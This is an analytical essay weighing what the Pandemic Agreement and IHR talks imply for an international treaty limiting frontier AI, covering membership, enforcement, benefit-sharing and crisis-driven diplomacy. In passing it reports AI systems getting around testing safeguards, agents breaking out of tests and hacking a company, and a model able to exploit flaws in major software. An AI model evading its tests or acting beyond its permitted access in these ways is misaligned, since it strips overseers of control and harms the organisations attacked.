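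An outbreak can start in any country, so early detection depends on the weakest surveillance system. This is why nearly every state belongs to the IHR. But in health, other countries can often strengthen a weak system, because a government that fails to detect outbreaks usually lacks money and trained staff. Donors can pay for both, and the government has good reason to accept the help.

A limit on training frontier models requires restraint from only a few countries, but among them it works like a weakest-link good. If either the United States or China broke the limit, the world would still face whatever model that country built, even if the other complied. The country that broke the limit would be one of the richest and most capable in the world, so foreign aid would not persuade it to comply, and few governments could bear the consequences of punishing it.

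A treaty that needs fewer countries is not necessarily easier to get. If each of 190 countries had a 99% chance of joining, independently of the others, the chance that all would join would be 0.99¹⁹⁰, or about 15%. If only two countries were needed and each had a 50% chance, the chance that both would join would be 25%. These are not forecasts, because governments do not decide independently, but two doubtful countries can be almost as great an obstacle as 190 willing ones. The health treaty would also do some good with 180 members, whereas the AI limit might do none if only one of the two countries joined.

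The treaty would also need a few countries besides the United States and China. Taiwan makes most of the world's cutting-edge AI chips, and a Dutch company, ASML, is the main supplier of the machines that print them. Help from Taiwan and the Netherlands would make it much harder for anyone else to evade a limit. Taiwan belongs to neither the UN nor WHO, so negotiators would have to find a form of membership that China accepted, as they did when Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization as a customs territory. More countries will be needed if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power.

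Some duties would need far more members from the start. Anyone can run a model whose weights are public, so Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would have to apply almost everywhere. A treaty could therefore bind many states to rules on use and only a few to limits on training, though the states outside the smaller group might object to having no say in those limits.

### Making it costly to stay out

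Negotiators can write a treaty so that no country has to restrain itself first. The Pandemic Agreement will enter into force when any sixty states have ratified it, so it could take effect even if no large vaccine producer joined. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 instead requires ratification by 44 named countries with nuclear technology. An AI treaty that required ratification by both the United States and China would protect each from being the only one bound. But this kind of rule also lets any named country keep the treaty from taking effect, and after thirty years the test ban is still not in force. The United States and China have both signed but not ratified it.

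Barrett has long praised a different method, the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. Members could not trade ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so each new member made it more expensive to stay out. Members of an AI treaty could refuse to buy AI services from companies in countries that had not joined. This would put real pressure on a small country. It might fail against the United States, because members would be giving up chips and models they depend on, unless they could get good replacements from China or make their own. If the United States joined first, its control of chips would make the method very powerful against nearly everyone else.

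### What would poorer countries get?

In the PABS talks, poorer countries are bargaining for a share of vaccines in exchange for sharing pathogens. In an AI treaty, the counterpart to vaccines would be computing power and access to models.

Participants in the Bridgetown summit proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips on which most AI runs, to give every country basic computing power. Governments, companies and philanthropies would pay for them. Mottley said that each country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, promised in September to set up a global AI hub with development banks and companies, for uses such as health and food security.

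In *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), the Chinese legal scholar Jianyun Huang goes further, proposing that the World AI Cooperation Organization have a technology-transfer fund, paid for by its advanced members, and a jointly run pool of computing power. Developers of high-risk systems built with public money would also have to share technology as a condition of their licences. That condition is the closest to PABS, because it ties the benefit to something the company needs. It is Huang's proposal and is not part of the agreement that the 29 countries signed.

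Computing power would be easier to promise credibly than vaccines. A country has to hand over its vaccines during a pandemic, when its own citizens want them most. It could provide computing time every month, and the recipients would soon notice if it stopped. But unlike vaccines, a large enough pool of chips could help another country build the systems that the treaty was meant to limit. A pool for basic needs would be far too small for that today, and its managers could record what people used it for. Giving countries access to models through the developer's servers would be safer still, but it would leave them dependent on the developer, which Mottley and others want to avoid.

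### What could they withhold?

As Xinhua describes them, the Bridgetown pools are aid, with nothing specific due in return, so donors can easily announce them and later cut them. Poorer countries would have a stronger claim if they had something to trade, but they hold nothing as valuable to an AI company as a new virus sample is to a vaccine maker.

Evidence of AI incidents is the closest equivalent to a pathogen sample. If an AI agent attacks a bank in Nairobi, investigators there may find evidence that would help protect banks everywhere. The Kenyan government would lose its bargaining power once it shared that evidence, as it would with a pathogen sequence. But the developer may have a fuller record of what its agent did, and withholding the evidence would leave other poor countries exposed to the same attack.

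Their customers could give these countries more influence. Companies want users in countries such as Brazil and Indonesia, which are large enough that losing access would hurt the companies. A small country could not make this threat alone, but a bloc could, much as African countries have negotiated together in Geneva. Brazil and Indonesia have both joined China's organisation, which might one day serve as such a bloc. But China has its own AI companies to promote, so its interests would not always match those of poorer members. Countries could also bargain with minerals, or with land and electricity for data centres, but companies can usually find these in more than one country, and withholding them would take years to have much effect.

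In a treaty that limits frontier AI, the most useful thing for other countries to withhold may be a promise not to host developers who want to escape the limit. The treaty's members would need that promise, so a country with cheap electricity and no AI industry could ask for computing power and technology in exchange. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons similarly give up the right to acquire them and receive help with peaceful nuclear technology. The promise is worth little while only a few countries have enough chips to train a frontier model, but its value will rise as training gets cheaper.

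The big AI powers could weaken this bargaining position before any talks begin. The United States or China could offer individual governments chips or cheap access to models in return for political support or a promise to keep the other's companies out. The United States already makes separate deals with governments for pathogen samples. A poor country might do well from such an offer, especially if both powers wanted its support, but after accepting it would have less reason to hold out with the rest.

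## Do the accords' failings count against an AI treaty?

The Pandemic Agreement's troubles count against an AI treaty only if the same causes would affect AI talks. Commentators disagree about what caused the troubles, so they give different advice about AI.

### Did the Agreement lack a purpose?

David Manheim blames the Agreement's weakness on the lack of an agreed aim. He argues that when most countries share a clear goal, they can start negotiating without the details and still end up with a strong treaty. Without such a goal, he says, governments filled the Pandemic Agreement with separate projects, from supply chains to animal health. An AI treaty could start from the single goal that nobody builds superintelligence until experts are sure it is safe. Manheim's model is nuclear arms control, in which governments tried to avoid nuclear war through a series of treaties, from the partial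 test ban of 1963 to New START in 2010.

The Pandemic Agreement requires each party to draw up prevention plans, monitor its own preparedness and report on how it applies the treaty, so he overstates his case when he writes that it contains no actual commitments and does not include preventing pandemics. He is closer to right about commitments that would heavily burden a government, since negotiators qualified nearly all of those.

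His diagnosis is partly right, because rich and poor countries wanted different treaties from the start. But they also shared the goal of preventing another pandemic, which was about as clear as the goal he proposes for AI. They disagreed about what each would have to pay for, hand over or let others monitor. The same governments finished the IHR amendments without settling those differences, mostly by dropping the proposals that divided them.

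It is also doubtful that states share Manheim's goal for AI. In September 2026, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which warned that capable systems had recently got around testing safeguards. At its launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined, according to a notice from Finland's president, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They asked for mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026), but not for a ban on superintelligence.

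The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which Canada's prime minister published on 9 November, describes a common interest in advanced AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments and companies at the Paris meeting pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings of serious incidents. A government could support all this and still hope its own companies build superintelligence first. The United States rejects international control of AI altogether.

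The nuclear comparison is popular. In September a candidate for UN Secretary-General called for regulating AI much like nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). Nuclear history shows how long governments can share a goal without agreeing on a treaty. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear weapons under international control, and the Soviet Union replied with a plan to ban them. Both said they wanted to prevent a nuclear arms race, but the United States wanted inspections in place before it gave up its bombs, and the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 22 years later. Manheim himself says the world was lucky that nuclear weapons programs advanced slowly in those decades. He also says nuclear powers have generally promised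 not to use the weapons first. However, the United States, Russia, Britain and France make no such promise.

The later American and Soviet limits depended on each side being able to check what the other was doing. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a treaty proposal, borrows this kind of checking from the START treaties. Under the proposal, the United States and China would confirm that a data center had closed in much the same way that inspectors confirmed that missiles had been removed.

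Talks on autonomous weapons are a more recent test of Manheim's view, and they don't support it. Their aim, to restrict weapons that choose and attack targets without human control, is fairly specific. Governments began discussing this in 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus. Twelve years later, ministers and UN officials at a New York forum were still calling on states to begin negotiating a binding text, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). A clear purpose probably helps negotiators, but only if the countries that would have to make concessions share it.

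### Would an AI disaster be enough?

COVID-19, with an estimated 19 to 36 million excess deaths, should have been a strong reason to cooperate, but the treaty that followed was weak. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study for Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) try to explain why some crises lead to new international rules and others don't. They think binding rules on frontier AI are close to impossible now and may become possible only after a crisis.

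Wilkinson and colleagues drew on published research and expert interviews to compare COVID-19 with the financial crisis of 2007–08 and the WannaCry attack of May 2017. WannaCry, malicious software that locked files for ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments before a researcher stopped it by buying a web address. They chose the three cases because they differed in scale and in how governments responded. The table sets out their explanation.

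| Condition for success | Financial crisis | WannaCry | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The major powers suffer alike | Banks failed and credit froze in all major economies | It struck at random in about 100 countries | Governments competed for vaccines and blamed each other |
| Suitable institutions already exist | Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 | Britain had a new cybersecurity center, but no international body had jurisdiction | WHO was already weak and could not enforce its advice |
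| People agree on what happened | Specialists understood how the panic spread | Attackers used a known flaw that had a fix | The origin was disputed and expertise became political |
| Someone has accepted authority to act | Central banks and treasuries used emergency powers | Technical experts led the response | Each government went its own way |
| Result | The Financial Stability Board and stricter capital rules for banks | Reforms in Britain, few internationally | An Agreement whose key guidance is missing or non-binding |

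This account is plausible, but three cases are too few to establish it. Four conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, and three cases cover at most three of those combinations. Only the financial crisis led to strong international rules, and according to the study it met all four conditions, so we can't tell from it which ones mattered. Even in that case, poorer countries had little say in rules that later affected them.

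Some of the judgments also seem to depend on knowing the outcome. COVID-19 damaged every major economy at once, much as the financial crisis did. Health had a UN agency and binding regulations before the pandemic, which is more than most fields have, yet the study describes the pandemic as a case with no institutional foundations to build on. Chernobyl, which Wilkinson and colleagues count as a success, doesn't fit well either. The harm was concentrated in the Soviet Union and parts of Europe, and everyone knew which government to blame, but states still agreed on a notification convention within months.

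The study's conclusion about COVID-19 also leaves out the IHR amendments, though they support its broader claim that crises speed up the use of existing procedures and rarely create new ones.

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting AI agreements before a crisis. States would settle the scope and main obligations now, write the text in modules that they could adapt to the crisis, and rely where possible on existing enforcement bodies. The precedent is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added the refrigerants called HFCs to the Montreal Protocol. American officials had led the drafting years before enough governments were willing to adopt it. Kigali is a good argument for having a draft ready, but it also shows that governments can sometimes strengthen a treaty without a disaster.

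The study's other advice is mostly for individual governments and companies:

- Give national AI safety institutes a formal role in a crisis, with the money to carry it out.
- Pass emergency powers that take effect under defined conditions and remain subject to the courts.
- Build ways to pause or shut down a dangerous model.
- Set up private channels between rival governments, like the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington.
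- Prepare joint investigations, so that governments can agree on the cause before rival explanations take hold.

Most of this would be useful even if the theory about crises is wrong. The draft treaty is the harder part. Wilkinson and colleagues would let states postpone difficult questions about enforcement, sovereignty and who bears the cost, but the PABS talks got stuck on similar questions. A draft that left these questions out would save time on definitions and procedure, but governments would still have to negotiate the main terms during the crisis.

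The events of 2026 are a partial test. In the spring Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. The alarm that followed opened a "rare window" for international policy, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). In May the United States and China said they would reopen government talks on AI safety, paused since 2024. Trump then asked developers to voluntarily let American agencies test new models for 30 days before release. Some companies had reportedly lobbied against a longer period. In July OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and the leaders' call and the Paris pledges followed in the months after. None of these steps created a binding international duty.

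They were responses to warnings, and a disaster might produce more. But Mythos was also an unpromising crisis by the study's test, because the major powers did not face it equally. American agencies and a few dozen mostly American organisations could use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses, while most other governments had no access.

### Will the political moment ever come?

In his March 2025 essay *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Anton Leicht is more pessimistic about agreeing on rules in advance. He thinks treaties and institutions designed before transformative AI arrives will nearly always fail, however good the design, because the problem is political.

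He begins with incentives, arguing that the United States needs little from an international agreement because it can regulate its companies through its own laws. Verification would require both the United States and China to open closely guarded models to outsiders. Other countries have little to bargain with, and the two leading countries may suspect them of using a treaty to catch up.

Leicht also argues that governments disagree about how important AI is. His evidence is an American plan that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. Governments that understood what was at stake would have fought over their tier, he says, but few did. Governments' views will also change while they negotiate, as happened with the EU's AI Act. It began as technical regulation of products, but when AI became politically important, heads of government reopened compromises that officials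 had made, and the Act almost failed.

The pandemic talks support his point about incentives better than his point about changing views. The countries with large drug industries resisted binding duties throughout, as his theory predicts. But the main positions hardly changed between 2021 and 2026, and the largest reversal, the American one, followed an election rather than a new understanding of pandemics. Views on AI have changed quickly since he wrote, mostly toward more concern. Far more leaders now talk about AI at the UN, and several heads of AI companies have asked for international rules. His claim that governments are barely aware of AI is therefore out of date, but his claim about American incentives has held up so far.

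Leicht proposes preparing instead for narrow agreements made in response to events. A cyberattack might make governments want to stop a particular misuse, or an arms race might become too expensive for the countries leading it. He cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships once Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships. He also cites the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which did not last but dealt with one risk from one country and won Chinese and Russian support. He expects leaders to make such deals at short notice in late-night meetings, and points to the Treaty of Versailles as a warning of how badly that can go.

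He therefore wants short proposals ready "in the drawer", written in terms that security or labor ministries already use, so that leaders can adopt one part without the rest. He also wants experts to inform governments that might mediate, such as Switzerland, Qatar and India. Leicht went further in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), urging safety advocates to appeal to these countries' national interests instead of promoting global governance.

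Leicht's distinction between preventive and reactive agreements is hard to apply. The Iran deal was meant to prevent a bomb Iran had not built. He calls it reactive because people already knew how destructive nuclear weapons were. By that standard, an AI treaty signed next year might count as reactive too, since AI agents have already broken out of tests and hacked a company. If nearly any successful treaty can count as a reaction to something, the theory is difficult to prove wrong.

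States have also made some plainly preventive treaties. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids putting nuclear weapons in orbit, which no country had done, and a 1995 protocol bans lasers designed to blind people, which armies had barely begun to develop. Members gave up little by joining, since few governments badly wanted these weapons. Frontier AI is far more valuable to the countries that have it, so Leicht may be right about a limit on training even though prevention has worked elsewhere.

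### Is a weak treaty a foothold?

Defenders of the pandemic accords often say that a weak text is a start because it gives governments a regular meeting, a staff and a habit of reporting, and lets them add stricter duties when more of them are willing. Critics reply that a weak treaty takes up diplomats' time and lets governments claim to have dealt with the problem.

People already disagree in this way about AI. *Drei-Punkte-Plan formuliert* (Reich, 2026) reports that some critics called the leaders' appeal of September 2026 a sham solution. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, welcomed that week's calls for pacing but said they weren't enough. He wanted every country to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, bar companies that ignore safety rules from its market, and stop the development of self-improving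 AI.

Weak treaties have turned out both ways, as the table shows.

| Treaty | At the start | What happened later | A likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone convention, 1985 | Research and cooperation | Binding cuts from 1987, which members tightened several times | Companies could sell substitutes |
| Air pollution convention for Europe and North America, 1979 | A general promise to reduce pollution | Eight protocols, including a 30% cut in sulfur emissions | Shared monitoring showed whose pollution landed where |
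| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Inspections of the material that states declared | Wider inspections from 1997, for states that accept them | Inspectors had found a secret program in Iraq |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | A ban without inspections | Talks on inspections collapsed in 2001 | The United States rejected the draft |
| Climate convention, 1992 | A general aim for emissions | Binding targets for rich countries in 1997, then targets that each country sets for itself | Cuts were expensive and some large emitters avoided them |

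The Biological Weapons Convention is the critics' best evidence. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. The treaty did not cause that program, but other members had no way to discover it, and half a century later they still have no inspectors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a similar weakness, because its inspectors checked only what governments declared. North Korea joined it, withdrew and tested a bomb. But South Africa dismantled its weapons and then joined, and the inspections became stricter.

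The treaties that grew stronger mostly did so after members learned something new or found a cheaper way to comply. Regular meetings helped members act on these developments, but annual climate talks haven't produced comparable results. The IHR have also grown in scope since 1969, though slowly. The Pandemic Agreement can't serve as a starting point for stronger rules until it enters into force.

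False comfort is harder to measure, since nobody can observe what governments would have done without the weak treaty. A more specific danger in AI is that a partial limit could be worse than no limit. Leicht makes this argument in his March 2026 essay *Press Play To Continue*, which opposes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt data center construction. He argues that if only the United States paused, chips, money and researchers would eventually regroup elsewhere, possibly in countries where voters have no influence over AI. He thinks Congress would probably pass the popular part before an election and leave the difficult treaty for later.

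The bill tries to address this by banning exports of advanced American chips to countries without comparable laws, according to a summary quoted in the discussion of *contra leicht on ai pauses*. Leicht answers that supply chains would move over time and that other countries already have chips. He may be underestimating the delay, because replacing American computing power would probably take years, and supporters of a pause want those years for safety research. But he is right that a limit loses much of its value if a capable country stays outside it.

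Incident reporting is different because even if only ten countries share warnings about dangerous models, those ten are better informed, and other countries gain little by staying out. Leicht in effect accepts the foothold argument for disclosure but not for limits. His own plan for the United States begins with reporting rules and whistleblower protection, then adds independent auditors, and then stricter rules once the auditors have found specific problems.

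### How much can one case show?

People cite the Pandemic Agreement because it is recent and well known, but it may not be typical. WHO's own record is mixed, since its tobacco convention was in force within two years of its adoption.

A simple formula shows how much difference one case should make. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next attempt succeeds, given s successes in n earlier attempts:

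chance of success = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

Someone who knows of no earlier treaties puts the chance that the next one succeeds at 1/2. If the first case is a failure, the estimate falls to 1/3. Someone who already knows of 20 comparable treaties, half of them successful, also starts at 1/2, but one more failure lowers the estimate only to 11/23, or 48%. This calculation assumes that the cases are alike and that each is clearly a success or a failure. An AI treaty differs from a pandemic treaty in important ways, and the Pandemic Agreement may yet enter into force, so the agreement should probably count as less than one full failure.

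Comparing the two accords is somewhat more informative. The same governments negotiated both in the same years after the same disaster, so those factors can't explain why they finished one and not the other. The comparison is still imperfect, because the Pandemic Agreement talks took on the hardest disputes.

Governments could agree on AI, which many of them want, even if they can't agree on pandemics, which nobody wants. People often infer the opposite from the accords, but arms control is a counterexample. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted nuclear missiles and still limited them, because each got a limit on the other's missiles in return. In the pandemic talks, the countries with vaccines were giving up something of value for access to pathogens that they might get by other means. What each side receives in return may matter more than whether everyone dislikes the danger.

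Several features of the pandemic talks would probably recur in AI talks open to every country. Many of the same governments would take part, with the same distrust and the same dislike of strict accountability. If they decided by consensus, a few governments could hold up the rest. Private companies would own the technology while only states signed the treaty, and poorer countries would ask for a share of the benefits. An election could reverse a leading government's position during the talks.

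Other features of the accords don't carry over to AI, and some of these differences favor an AI treaty while others count against it. The exchange of pathogens for vaccines has no close equivalent in AI. A limit on training would need far fewer countries than a pandemic treaty, and inspectors can count large data centers more easily than they can watch for a new virus everywhere. But AI has no equivalent of the WHO or of the International Health Regulations to build on, its rules would go out of date faster, and the governments whose consent matters most are competing to build the technology the treaty would restrain.
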